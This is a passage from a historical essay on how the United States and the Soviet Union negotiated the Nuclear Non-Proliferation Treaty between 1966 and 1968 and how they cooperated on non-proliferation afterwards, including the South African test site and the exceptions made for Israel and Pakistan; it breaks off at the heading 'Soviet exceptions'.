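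Selezneva credits the phrase to Gromyko. Timerbaev credits it to Leonard Meeker, the State Department's legal adviser, citing Bunn's testimony. Timerbaev's account is more convincing because, as a Soviet negotiator, he had little reason to give an American the credit. Gromyko recommended on 12 October that Moscow accept the American wording, after the Americans told him that it covered transfer to a bloc as well as to a nation. The Soviet government agreed on 10 November. Its negotiators asked a week later for an explicit mention of transfer to a bloc, but they apparently had permission to accept the wording without it.

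In early December the two delegations recommended Articles I and II to their governments, and the wording went into the final treaty unchanged. Article II does not forbid non-nuclear states from helping one another make weapons, a gap that Timerbaev attributes to a lack of foresight. The Soviet draft of 1965 would also have banned preparations for making a bomb. Sweden, which had done weapons research, objected, and Article II bans manufacture but does not mention preparations.

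### Three cases

If NATO had built the fleet after all, Article I would have prevented the United States from giving it warheads, even with an American veto over their use, because the article bans transfer of the weapons themselves as well as of control over them. On 15 October Rusk assured Johnson that the draft then under discussion would permit a multilateral body with non-nuclear members, provided that the body did not own the warheads. The final text does not cover delivery vehicles, so the allies could perhaps have avoided the ban by owning the ships and missiles while the United States owned the warheads. Nobody tried this, and the Soviets, who believed that they had banned the MLF, would surely have protested if anyone had.

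The treaty allows American nuclear bombs at a West German air base in peacetime. American soldiers guard them, so the United States has transferred neither the bombs nor control over them, and the German aircraft that would carry them are not nuclear weapons. But if the president released a bomb in a war and a German crew flew it to its target, that would look very much like a transfer. The United States answered that the treaty would stop applying once there was a decision to go to war. No article of the treaty contains that exception, however, and Gromyko had accepted it only for a general war, which might not include a limited war in which the president released a few bombs.

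The third case is a future European federation that includes France or Britain. On the American reading, the federation could inherit that member's nuclear status, because one nuclear power would have replaced another. It would have to control its own defence and all foreign policy bearing on its external security, but could leave other matters to its members. A looser European defence organisation would not qualify and would count as a recipient, so nobody could transfer a weapon to it. Article I does not mention succession, so this conclusion rests entirely on interpretation. It mattered to those in Bonn and Rome who hoped for a united Europe and did not want the treaty to fix its nuclear status in advance.

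### The interpretations shown to Moscow

The allies wanted to know in writing what the new articles permitted. In January 1967 West German diplomats put twelve questions to Foster. The Americans reduced these to four, wrote answers, and shared both with NATO in April. They stated that the treaty did not deal with delivery vehicles, allied consultation and planning, or the deployment of American weapons on allied territory, and that it would not bar a federal Europe from inheriting the nuclear status of one of its members.

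Rusk saw that the answers would be worthless if Moscow contradicted them, because opponents of the treaty in West Germany and Italy would then have a pretext for opposing it. But asking for formal Soviet approval would invite a refusal, so the Americans aimed for "Soviet silence, or non-contradiction". On 28 April 1967 Foster handed the questions and answers to Roshchin in Geneva. According to Timerbaev, the Americans did not ask for public approval but made clear that they could not ratify the treaty if the Soviets objected.

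Alberque writes that the Soviets received the document without comment and did not mention NATO again in the Geneva negotiations. Timerbaev, however, describes a later exchange about the possibility of a federal Europe. On 27 May Roshchin told Foster orally that the Soviet Union would not be bound by a unilateral interpretation on this point, and that the United States alone was responsible for what it told its allies. Foster replied on 2 June that he was not asking the Soviets to agree. Roshchin did not object to the answers on stationing or consultation. Privately, Moscow thought a nuclear-armed European federation too unlikely to be worth disputing.

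Rusk presented the same interpretations to the Senate in July 1968, after the treaty had opened for signature, and the Soviet government did not react. The Soviets had told the Americans that they would postpone ratification until they heard how the administration explained the treaty to Congress. Both countries completed ratification on 5 March 1970. The Soviet government thus did not object to the stationing of American weapons in Europe, though it had nearly three years to do so before the treaty bound it.

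### What each side gave up, and the later dispute

The Americans gave up the fleet and any lesser scheme that would have made their allies part-owners of nuclear warheads, and they offended West Germany by writing the text with Moscow. The Soviets stopped trying to keep West German officers out of nuclear planning and West German pilots out of nuclear training, and they accepted that thousands of American warheads would stay in Western Europe. Timerbaev thinks the United States conceded more, since it had to overcome resistance from its allies and within its own government. But by the autumn of 1966 Congress would not have armed the fleet and Erhard no longer expected it, so Johnson gave up little he could still have obtained. Gromyko had little hope of getting the American weapons out of Europe. The agreement also left each superpower free to station its own weapons on its allies' territory.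 The Soviet Union did this too, and Timerbaev says Moscow had this in mind when it accepted the American deployments.

The Soviet Union still thought that nuclear sharing violated the spirit of the treaty, Selezneva writes, but it kept its criticism quiet while its own weapons were in Eastern Europe. After the Cold War those weapons all went back to Russia, while some American bombs remained in Western Europe. In 2014 Russia began to accuse NATO of breaking the treaty. At the 2015 review conference its delegate, Mikhail Ulyanov, said that the alliance violated Articles I and II when it trained servicemen from non-nuclear states to use nuclear weapons and included them in nuclear planning. Selezneva attributes the timing to the general crisis in relations and to an American accusation that Russia had violated the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles.

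Alberque, who was a NATO official when he wrote, replies that the two governments drafted the articles together so that NATO's arrangements would be compatible with them. Selezneva calls the outcome "an agreement to disagree", in which Moscow accepted the arrangements in practice without endorsing the American reading. The record supports Alberque on planning and stationing, because the Americans stated their view of both in writing and Moscow had ample opportunity to object. Many of Gromyko's assurances survive only in American memoranda, but Timerbaev confirms from the Soviet side that his instructions treated consultation as acceptable. The evidence on training is thinner, because although Soviet negotiators dropped the words that would have prohibited it, the four answers Foster gave Roshchin do not mention it. Because Roshchin refused to be bound by a unilateral interpretation, Russia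 can still argue that it never adopted the American one.

In 1999, fifteen years before the accusation, Timerbaev wrote that the United States should bring its remaining bombs home from Europe. He called their presence there a relic of the Cold War, but said it was "strictly legal" and did not conflict with the treaty he had helped to draft.

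## 1967–1968: from identical drafts to a joint treaty

The two governments had agreed on Articles I and II by December 1966 but needed another fifteen months to finish the rest of the treaty. They did most of the work privately in Geneva, then presented it to the other members of the ENDC.

### How the co-chairmen worked

New wording often began with junior members of the two delegations, who could try out a phrase without committing anyone. If it looked promising, the co-chairmen, Foster and Roshchin, discussed it and referred it to their capitals. Timerbaev recalls that the delegations talked almost entirely in English. The Soviets did not insist on equal use of Russian, because that would have slowed the work. They translated texts for Moscow once the two sides had provisionally agreed on them.

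At a meeting on 1 September 1967, Roshchin handed Foster a draft article on safeguards that Moscow had not yet seen, as Foster reported that evening in *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1967). Roshchin could not predict whether his superiors would accept the draft, but he would recommend it. Foster was equally unsure how Washington and its allies would respond, but promised to suggest that his government try it out on the allies. They also agreed to guard against leaks.

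Each side then had to manage its own allies. The Americans consulted theirs in the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, and in many separate talks. The Soviets had less trouble, and Timerbaev remembers friction only with Romania. Its delegates told Western diplomats what went on in the meetings of the socialist countries, so the Soviets stopped giving them the more confidential information. When both governments were satisfied, the co-chairmen submitted identical texts, each as his own government's draft.

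The committee worked by consensus, so in theory any member could have blocked the treaty. But by August 1967 Roshchin had told Foster that, although the committee could not endorse a text without unanimity, the co-chairmen could still find a way to send their draft to the General Assembly with an account of the debate. The other sixteen members could therefore criticise the draft and propose changes, but could not stop it from reaching the Assembly.

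### Three drafts

The co-chairmen submitted identical drafts on 24 August 1967 and 18 January 1968, and a single joint draft on 11 March 1968. Articles I and II stayed the same throughout.

| Subject | August 1967 | January 1968 | March 1968 | Who pressed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | A heading with no text | Every non-nuclear party must make an agreement with the IAEA | Unchanged | Both sponsors wanted an article, and Euratom's members influenced its wording |
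| Disarmament | Preamble only | An article requiring negotiations in good faith | The article adds "at an early date" and mentions nuclear disarmament | Mexico, then Sweden |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | A promise in the preamble to share the benefits | A separate article | Kept | Mexico |
| Duration | Unlimited | 25 years, after which the parties decide on an extension | Unchanged | Italy and West Germany |
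| Review | One conference after five years | One conference after five years | Further conferences every five years if a majority asks | Sweden, among others |

The U.S. Department of State's *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967), which American embassies gave to foreign governments with the August draft, argued that a treaty of unlimited duration would inspire confidence. Washington gave up unlimited duration to accommodate Italy and West Germany and accepted a 25-year term, although Chancellor Kiesinger of West Germany had wanted a much shorter one.

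The sponsors conceded less on amendments. Under the August draft, an amendment needed the approval of a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's governing board. It would then have bound all parties. In the final treaty, an amendment binds only the parties that ratify it, but each nuclear-weapon state in the treaty can still veto any amendment.

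### The dispute over Article III

In November 1966 the Soviet Union had proposed that every non-nuclear party accept IAEA monitoring of all its peaceful nuclear work. Its main concern was West Germany, and it would not accept inspection of its own plants. West Germany was already inspected by Euratom, the atomic energy community it had formed with France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Soviet diplomats called this self-inspection. In December Foster advised Johnson that Moscow would never accept a system in which America's allies inspected one another. Rusk also worried that other groups of countries might form "small 'families'" and claim the same right.

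Euratom's members resisted partly because they feared industrial spying. In 1964 a senior French atomic official had complained to the head of the American Atomic Energy Commission that IAEA inspectors could come from "any country, like Russia". The members also hoped to build a united Europe on institutions such as Euratom, which legally owned all the fissionable material for peaceful use in their six countries. Another problem was that France, as a nuclear-weapon state, would be exempt from the treaty's inspections and might escape inspection altogether if the IAEA's system replaced Euratom's. Italian officials predicted that nuclear investment would then move to France.

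They also worried about fuel because the article banned supplies without safeguards. Euratom got uranium from the United States and could lose it if its talks with the IAEA failed.

Roshchin's text of 1 September partly met these objections. It gave countries two years to make agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", which the Soviet delegation understood to mean that Euratom could negotiate for its members. It emphasized nuclear material, though it also extended inspection to the plants. According to the U.S. State Department's declassified history, officials in Washington saw "considerable movement" in it. The West Germans and Italians thought it worse than the previous American draft. Roshchin's text did not limit the IAEA to verifying Euratom's system, and the Italians thought IAEA inspection might begin automatically if there was no agreement after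 two years, the kind of deadline diplomats called a "guillotine".

In late October the five non-nuclear members of Euratom settled on five principles:

1. Safeguards should apply to nuclear material and not to facilities.
2. An agreement between Euratom and the IAEA should govern safeguards in their countries.
3. The IAEA should verify Euratom's safeguards, in a way that the two organisations would negotiate.
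4. Existing supply obligations to Euratom should continue until there was an agreement.
5. Nothing in the article, such as a time limit, should weaken Euratom's position in those negotiations.

On 31 October the North Atlantic Council noted that the United States would resume talks with Moscow, without committing the allies to the result. Two days later Fisher, Foster's deputy, gave Roshchin a new American text. It required each non-nuclear party to negotiate an agreement with the IAEA and accept the safeguards which that agreement laid down. The agreement had to conform to the agency's statute and safeguards system. The new text dropped the sentence extending inspection to facilities but kept the two-year timetable, so it only partly met the fifth principle. The Americans told their allies that any country could protect itself by waiting to ratify.

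Roshchin complained that the phrase "IAEA safeguards" never appeared in the text. He told Fisher he did not know how to explain this to the Soviet Union's allies, who had accepted inspection on the understanding that there would be a single system. On 9 November he suggested moving a few words so that the safeguards themselves, and not just the agreement, had to be in accordance with the IAEA's system. John Leddy, who ran European affairs at the State Department, thought this would force Euratom to accept inspections by the IAEA itself, instead of just having its own inspections checked. British officials thought that the two versions differed mainly in presentation, and that adding a comma to the American text might settle the matter.

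Foster defended the American text in Geneva but privately advised Rusk to accept Roshchin's. Rusk refused and appealed directly to Gromyko. On 13 November Gromyko answered that the Euratom countries were trying to evade honest verification and to blackmail the Soviet Union. He said checking Euratom's work would mean only checking papers. Roshchin then withdrew his own compromise.

Washington asked its allies to choose between the American text, Roshchin's and a British one. Canada, Denmark and Norway could accept any of them. West Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg would accept only the American text, and West Germany wanted further assurances even then. Italy would not support any of the three.

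To make inspection less one-sided, Johnson announced on 2 December that the United States would accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer two days later, but the Soviet Union did not. The inspections would not limit American weapons, but American companies would share some of the burden that West German industry complained about. Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, called the American offer a significant step towards equality.

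Some American officials thought the safeguards article was no longer worth the trouble. Philip Farley, a deputy assistant secretary of state, proposed on 5 December to replace it with a statement that safeguards were desirable. He argued that inspectors would see only declared plants, that a country determined to get a bomb could leave the treaty, and that neither superpower needed the article for its own security. The arms control agency replied that non-nuclear countries needed it to be sure of one another. Egypt, for example, would go on suspecting Israel unless inspectors visited Israeli plants, and such suspicion was a reason to build a bomb. The agency better explained why states without nuclear weapons might want inspection, though its argument does not refute Farley's point about secret plants.

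On 3 January 1968 Yuli Vorontsov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, told an American official that the Politburo, the Soviet party leadership, would have to decide this technical question. About two weeks later Moscow accepted the American text of 2 November. The final treaty includes the sentence Roshchin had called evasive but omits the British comma.

American analysts, in documents published by the National Security Archive, guessed that the Chinese nuclear tests and the Six Day War of June 1967 had given Moscow reasons beyond controlling West Germany to want the treaty. Vorontsov had warned in December that the non-nuclear countries were "gang[ing] up" against the two sponsors and that only a month or two remained for an agreement. The Americans keenest on the treaty had underestimated how much Moscow would concede for it. George McGhee, the ambassador in Bonn, came closer when he predicted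 in October that the Soviets might well make concessions to Euratom and the Germans.

Each side could present the article as a success. Moscow could point out that the text did not mention Euratom and required every non-nuclear party, including West Germany, to reach an agreement with the IAEA under that agency's rules. Euratom's members could say that they would negotiate their agreement together and keep their own inspectors. The article did not settle how often IAEA inspectors would enter a West German plant. Fisher thought they should use Euratom's records but carry out some inspections of their own, and he suspected that Bonn wanted no IAEA inspectors at all. Euratom and the IAEA did not sign their agreement until 1973, and the five countries waited until 1975 to ratify the treaty.

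### What the non-aligned states asked for

The non-aligned members of the committee wanted the nuclear powers to do something in return for their own promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The August preamble gave them only a declaration of intention. They had suggested that form themselves in a 1966 memorandum, as the American aide-mémoire noted, but by the autumn they wanted an obligation.

Mexico was the first to propose a specific article on nuclear disarmament. The sponsors accepted an obligation to negotiate, and in March 1968 they strengthened it as Sweden had asked, but they would not commit to any particular measure. In April Vikram Sarabhai, the head of India's atomic energy commission, told an American official that he could support the treaty if, among other things, the superpowers froze their nuclear forces, which neither was willing to do that year.

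The sponsors also resisted an Italian proposal that would have given the non-nuclear states some leverage. Foreign Minister Amintore Fanfani suggested that these states renounce nuclear weapons on the condition that the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament and on protection against nuclear attack. Fisher saw this as a competitor to the treaty.

The other main demand was for assurance about who would help a country that gave up the bomb if a nuclear power attacked or threatened it. The United States said in August that the subject was too complex, and the interests involved too divergent, to deal with in the treaty, and the sponsors worked on a Security Council resolution instead. In October the Americans drafted one based largely on earlier Soviet proposals. The draft recognised that a nuclear attack on a non-nuclear state would require the Council, and especially its nuclear members,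 to act immediately. It also welcomed some states' intention to provide or support assistance to a victim that had renounced nuclear weapons.

According to the instructions to the American delegation, the resolution and its accompanying declaration "would create no new security commitments". The nuclear powers would ask the Council to meet and urge it to act, though not necessarily with military force. They could already do this under the United Nations Charter. The Americans also removed a Soviet reference to punishing the aggressor.

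Trivedi, India's delegate, objected that the assurances looked like a "reward" for joining the treaty. He argued that a country should qualify simply by declaring that it would not make nuclear weapons. The October draft would have allowed this, though Trivedi apparently did not notice at first, but the final version did not.

The Security Council adopted the final version as Resolution 255 on 19 June 1968, by ten votes to none. Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstained. The resolution offered help only to non-nuclear parties to the treaty, though it covered threats of nuclear attack as well as attacks. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain each declared that they would seek immediate action by the Council. Since each could veto Council action, the assurance offered little protection against any of them. India's main fear was China. Beijing had no veto in 1968 because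 the government on Taiwan held the Chinese seat, but it took over the seat and its veto in 1971.

The sponsors failed to agree on a promise not to use nuclear weapons against countries that had none. They could promise to consult about another country's nuclear attack, but not to limit their own plans for a war in Europe. Foster had offered a promise that covered every non-nuclear party except those taking part in an attack supported by a nuclear-armed state. In February 1968, Vorontsov told George Bunn, the arms control agency's lawyer, that this was unacceptable because it would protect West Germany even though American nuclear weapons were stationed there. The Americans would not accept a version that treated allies hosting such weapons differently from other countries.

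### The charge of condominium

Beijing denounced the treaty as a fraud that the two superpowers had devised together to protect their nuclear dominance. Soviet officials had expected this since 1966. Others similarly accused the superpowers of condominium, or joint rule over everyone else.

A good deal of evidence supported it. The sponsors wrote the basic obligations in private before the committee saw a draft. They kept a veto over amendments and exempted themselves from inspection, except for the partial American offer. In November 1967 Gromyko told the American ambassador that their two governments should agree between themselves, and that Washington ought to be able to stop its allies from obstructing the treaty. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that American officials also planned to isolate India and similar countries at the 1968 General Assembly session, fearing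 they would sway the many members that could not build a bomb.

The sponsors replied that the treaty protected weak countries as well as strong ones. A country without nuclear weapons has most to fear from a neighbour that acquires them, and the treaty would give it some assurance that its neighbour had not. This was a good answer for countries whose rivals had no bomb yet and would sign, but a poor one for India, because China already had the bomb, the treaty would let it keep the bomb, and it had no intention of signing.

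The history of Article III also suggests that the superpowers could not simply dictate the terms. Five non-nuclear European countries delayed the article for months and obtained most of what they wanted. Mexico and Sweden changed the treaty's text too, with smaller concessions from the sponsors. India wanted more than either, and the sponsors gave it almost nothing on the points that mattered most to it. The sponsors controlled the drafting but could not make anyone sign, and they yielded most to allies whose signatures they needed.

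Pierre Messmer, the French defence minister, argued that the treaty would force non-nuclear states to tie themselves more closely to the nuclear powers. His argument was plausible, because a country that gives up its own deterrent may depend more on a protector. But according to Vorontsov, French officials privately assured the Soviets that they would not interfere and would work quietly to get West Germany to sign.

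India shared Brazil's objection to the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions. Sarabhai argued that either all countries should be free to make such devices or none should. The Americans answered that the devices used essentially the same technology as weapons, and offered to carry out explosions for other countries without charging for research and development. The technical argument was sound, and India's 1974 test, which it called peaceful, supported it. But it was also an argument for Sarabhai's second option, a ban that covered the superpowers too, and the United States still hoped to use such explosions itself.

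### The West German and Italian complaints

West Germany and Italy had American protection, so they had less reason to fear for their safety, but they resented the inequality. Roberto Gaja of the Italian foreign ministry said that his country's constitution forbade treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return. Italians also feared that the Soviets meant to use the safeguards to break up the European Community. Leddy replied that this was hard to believe when the Soviets had just changed their proposal to accommodate Euratom. He added that the Soviets would never accept inspection themselves, so insisting on it would only prevent agreement on Article III.

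The West Germans complained that the treaty was too rigid because it would bind them for decades, whatever happened to NATO or to the plans for European unity. Kiesinger told his defence advisers in January 1968 that Bonn should be a "good ally" and not stand in the way, but he wanted more flexibility first. His finance minister, Strauss, opposed the treaty outright and led a party that Kiesinger's coalition needed. The sponsors could point to the time limit, the review conferences and a clause that allowed a party to withdraw if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests.

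These concessions addressed much of the complaint about rigidity but left the division into two classes of state, which no version of the treaty could have removed without disarming the nuclear powers or letting others join them. Johnson joked that the Germans had practically written the treaty, but the West German government was still undecided about it when it opened for signature.

### The vote in the General Assembly

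The Assembly took up the joint draft in April 1968. The United States planned to avoid amendments but accept minor ones if they won votes. Mexico again asked for more, and American diplomats only partly succeeded in stopping it. The August draft had covered only the exchange of information about peaceful nuclear energy, but the final treaty also covers equipment and materials, and mentions the needs of developing countries.

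On 12 June the Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Cuba, Tanzania, Zambia and China's ally Albania voted against it. France, India, Brazil and Argentina abstained. Israel voted in favour but never signed. Most non-aligned countries also voted in favour, which weakens the claim that the superpowers had imposed the treaty on the rest of the world. But most of these countries had no prospect of building a bomb, so they were giving up much less than India or Brazil would have.

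The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and more than fifty other countries signed the treaty on 1 July 1968, but West Germany, Italy, India and Brazil did not.

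## 1968–1991: what the shared interest did after signature

On the day the treaty opened for signature, President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, announced talks on limiting their long-range nuclear missiles and their defences against them. The former Soviet negotiator Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, thinks the timing was deliberate, a sort of acknowledgement that Article VI depended mainly on the two largest arsenals. But the two countries did not agree on any limits until nearly four years later.

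### Limits on each other came later

Johnson had been asking for missile talks since January 1967. According to a summary by the State Department's Office of the Historian, his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, suggested to Ambassador Dobrynin that a curb on the arms race might encourage other countries to join a non-proliferation treaty. Johnson raised the matter with Kosygin in June 1967 at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin doubted they could achieve much during the turmoil in Vietnam and the Middle East, and wanted to deal with those conflicts first. Two months later, his government submitted its draft of the non-proliferation treaty in Geneva. Moscow was thus willing to restrain other countries during the Vietnam War before it was ready to discuss limits on its own arms.

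Kosygin agreed to missile talks in June 1968, and on 20 August he proposed that they begin in Geneva on 30 September. The White House planned a summit announcement for 21 August, but Warsaw Pact forces invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of the 20th, and Johnson postponed it. The Senate also put off its vote on the non-proliferation treaty. Johnson kept trying to arrange a summit until December, partly to help the treaty, but President-elect Nixon let Moscow know he objected. The Senate approved the treaty in March 1969, and the missile talks opened that November.

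The first limits on the two arsenals came in May 1972. One agreement restricted each country to two missile-defence sites, and another froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Neither agreement limited warheads, and both countries could put several on one missile.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads (estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 29,561 | about 9,400 |
| 1972 | about 27,900 (estimate) | about 14,500 |
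| 1986 | 23,317 | about 40,000 to 45,000 |

The American figure for 1968 comes from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), and the American figure for 1986 comes from NNSA's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021). The 1972 figures and the Soviet figure for 1968 are estimates from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table from the Indian disarmament campaign CNDP. The table's American estimate for 1972 is probably a little high, since the official counts were 25,830 in 1971 and 27,835 in 1973.

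The Soviet stockpile grew more than fourfold in the eighteen years after the treaty opened for signature. The American total fell by about a fifth as the United States retired older short-range weapons, but it continued the arms race by adding warheads to its long-range missiles.

### India's test and the suppliers' group

India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. India called the explosion peaceful, and it did not violate the treaty because India had never signed it. The superpowers were poorly placed to dismiss the idea of a peaceful explosion because both had carried them out. According to *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, a War on the Rocks article by the non-proliferation specialists William Potter and Sarah Bidgood, the Soviet Union conducted 122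 and the United States 27.

India's 1974 nuclear test showed that a country could get much of what it needed for a bomb from ordinary nuclear trade. Article III of the treaty required safeguards on exports to non-nuclear states, but France had not signed and was negotiating to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. The Americans wanted suppliers to agree on stricter rules, but Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, worried that pressing for them would make the United States look like "everyone's maiden aunt". His staff advised him to seek Soviet support first, and the Soviets turned out to be willing. Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll observed that Soviet policy was at least as restrictive as American policy on every kind of nuclear export.

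In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In guidelines published in 1978, its members agreed to require safeguards and a promise of no explosive use when they exported listed items, and to show restraint in selling enrichment or reprocessing plants. The guidelines did not require buyers to put all their nuclear plants under safeguards, a condition known as full-scope safeguards, so a country could still buy a safeguarded reactor and run a secret or uninspected plant beside it.

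According to an NTI essay, the Soviet Union regularly sided with the advocates of strict controls in the London talks on nuclear exports, and the Americans worked with it more often than with France, West Germany or Japan. Strict controls cost Moscow less than they cost those countries, because the Soviets sold reactors mostly to their own allies and usually took back the used fuel, while French and West German companies were competing for customers in the developing world. The division in London was therefore partly commercial. Other countries complained of "superpower collusion".

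The two governments also tried to ban radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, by the method they had used for the treaty. They spent two years drafting a convention and presented it jointly to the disarmament conference in Geneva. Other members wanted to expand its scope, and the draft disappeared from the agenda in the 1990s. A joint superpower text had got the non-proliferation treaty through the same forum, but few people feared radiological weapons, and superpower agreement alone was not enough to get them banned.

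### The South African test site

On 6 August 1977 the Soviet Union told Washington that South Africa was preparing to test a nuclear weapon in the Kalahari Desert. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, asked President Carter for "energetic efforts" to prevent a new nuclear state from emerging, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). He sent similar warnings to Britain, France and West Germany. History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* describes two 750-foot shafts that South Africa had drilled for underground explosions.

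American officials did not believe the warning at first. On 8 August Warren Christopher, the acting secretary of state, told Carter that there was no evidence of a test site (Christopher 1977). Two days later, officials drafted a reply asking Brezhnev for the site's coordinates, size and configuration; the National Security Archive has published the draft. An American satellite had already photographed the site on 4 July, but it is unclear when anyone in Washington studied the pictures.

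By 13 August the State Department had changed its mind. Philip Farley, who in 1967 had proposed dropping the treaty's safeguards article, now wrote that South Africa had probably built a test site. In *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, Farley (1977) proposed warning the South Africans at once and then demanding an inspection, together with France if possible, because France was the main supplier of their nuclear power programme. If South Africa refused, the United States would end all nuclear cooperation with it. Farley also feared that the matter would reach the UN Security Council before these steps could work. According to a draft letter to the French foreign minister, Washington was asking Moscow to take no action for a week.

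On 15 August Carter told Brezhnev privately that American reconnaissance had confirmed the Soviet report. The American ambassador warned the South Africans that a nuclear explosion would have "most serious consequences" for relations with the United States, and on 19 August Secretary of State Cyrus Vance set out the American evidence in a letter to their foreign minister (Vance, *Letter, US Secretary of State Vance to South African Foreign Minister Botha*, 1977). A cable of 22 August, the U.S. Department of State's *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977), lists the assurances Washington wanted. South Africa was to say that it neither had nor intended to develop nuclear explosives "for any purpose, peaceful or otherwise", that the Kalahari facility was not a test site, and that it would conduct no nuclear test of any kind. The Americans wanted peaceful explosions ruled out too because India had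 described its 1974 test as one.

South Africa gave its assurances and stopped preparing the test. The Wilson Center's *Telegram from South African Embassy in the US* (1977) reports that on 23 August Carter made the assurances public and called on South Africa to accept international safeguards.

Meanwhile, the Soviet news agency TASS had accused the United States, Israel and NATO countries of helping South Africa develop nuclear weapons. In private, Soviet officials took a different tone. An American diplomat described Foreign Minister Gromyko's remarks on the subject at the United Nations that September as "careful and moderate".

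NTI calls the cooperation "sustained", but White House officials said at the time that there were several exchanges with Moscow after Brezhnev's warning and then none. Their account appeared in a *New York Times* story that NZPA reprinted as *S.A. action eases East-West strain*. Britain, France and West Germany joined the campaign of diplomatic pressure on South Africa, but the Soviet Union did not, because it had no relations with the South African government.

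Both governments accepted some risk. According to War on the Rocks, Moscow probably knew where to look because of a spy in the South African navy, and sharing what it knew might have exposed the spy. Washington risked losing the help it wanted from South Africa in settling the conflicts in Rhodesia and Namibia. But South Africa was Moscow's enemy, so the Soviets did not have to restrain a friend. As with West Germany in the 1960s, they were asking the West to control a country on its own side.

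The intervention prevented a test but did not end South Africa's weapons programme. On 22 August 1977, Brzezinski's *Information Items* gave Carter an intelligence assessment that South Africa would continue the programme and eventually test. South Africa secretly built six weapons between 1979 and 1989 and dismantled them in 1990 and 1991, according to Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996*. Washington later settled for less than it had demanded in 1977. At a meeting in May 1981, according to Rabinowitz's *Advance Warning*, the South African foreign minister, Pik Botha, guaranteed President Reagan only that South Africa would tell the United States before it tested.

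### Regular consultations

From the mid-1970s to the late 1980s, American and Soviet officials of ambassadorial rank met every six months to discuss non-proliferation, as Potter (2009) recounts. Either side could raise any case that worried it. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and under both Carter and Reagan. By contrast, the Soviets walked out of the missile negotiations in late 1983 over new American missiles in Europe, and those talks did not resume until March 1985.

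It is hard to tell how much the meetings themselves accomplished. The best-documented success, in South Africa, came through messages between the two leaders. Potter claims only that regular consultations help governments share information and coordinate policy, and accepts that they don't ensure cooperation on difficult cases. When the superpowers did not cooperate, one of them usually needed the country concerned.

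### Israel

Israel had probably assembled its first nuclear weapons by the Six Day War of June 1967. In 1968 some American officials wanted to make the sale of Phantom fighter aircraft conditional on Israel signing the treaty. Johnson sold the aircraft without that condition. In September 1969 Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone, and no record of their conversation has become public. Later documents and recollections suggest that she agreed not to test or announce a weapon, and that he stopped pressing Israel to sign. American scientists stopped their regular visits to the Israeli reactor at Dimona.

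Kissinger, then national security adviser, had told Nixon that the minimum American aim might be to keep Israel's possession of the bomb from becoming an established international fact. Washington could then avoid a fight with a friendly government over weapons it was unlikely to give up. The arrangement also spared Moscow some pressure from Egypt and Syria to answer an open Israeli bomb. But it did nothing to stop the arsenal from growing. Brookings estimated that Israel had roughly 100 to 150 weapons in the mid-1990s.

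The exception complicated American policy elsewhere. According to the National Security Archive's *Vela Incident* (2016), Washington consulted Israel about South Africa's bomb in 1977 while suspecting the two countries of working together on nuclear weapons. Prime Minister Menachem Begin denied that they were. In September 1979 an American satellite detected a flash over the South Atlantic that looked like a nuclear explosion. A White House panel concluded that it probably was not one. *Vela Incident* argues that it was, and many who agree suspect Israel. If they are right, Israel broke its undertaking to Nixon and the United States did nothing about it.

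### Pakistan and the Afghan war

American policy towards Pakistan is more revealing because it changed with the war in Afghanistan. In August 1977 France told Washington that it would propose redesigning the reprocessing plant it had agreed to sell Pakistan so that the product could be used directly only as reactor fuel. Christopher told Carter that the plan seemed promising, but France abandoned the sale the next year. By then Pakistan was also working on uranium enrichment, a second route to the bomb, and in April 1979 Carter cut off most American aid because of it.

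Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. Pakistan was the main route by which the United States could send weapons to the Afghan resistance. Within days, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told him that non-proliferation could no longer dictate American security policy towards Pakistan. In 1981 Congress waived the ban on aid, and the Reagan administration offered Pakistan $3.2 billion over six years.

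In 1985 Congress made US aid to Pakistan conditional on the president certifying every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush certified this through 1989, although American intelligence had years of evidence that Pakistan was close to a bomb. China, which did not join the treaty until 1992, had given Pakistan a bomb design, according to American officials. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush declined to certify, and most aid stopped.

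The timing strongly suggests that the United States exempted Pakistan because of the war. It doesn't quite prove this, because the evidence of a finished weapon was also stronger in 1990 than in 1985. Still, Carter had cut off aid in 1979 on much weaker evidence than Reagan had while providing aid.

The United States did not break the treaty in either case, because it gave neither Israel nor Pakistan the help with weapons that Article I forbids. The treaty does not oblige anyone to punish a country that builds its own bomb or to withhold money and aircraft from it.

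### Soviet exceptions

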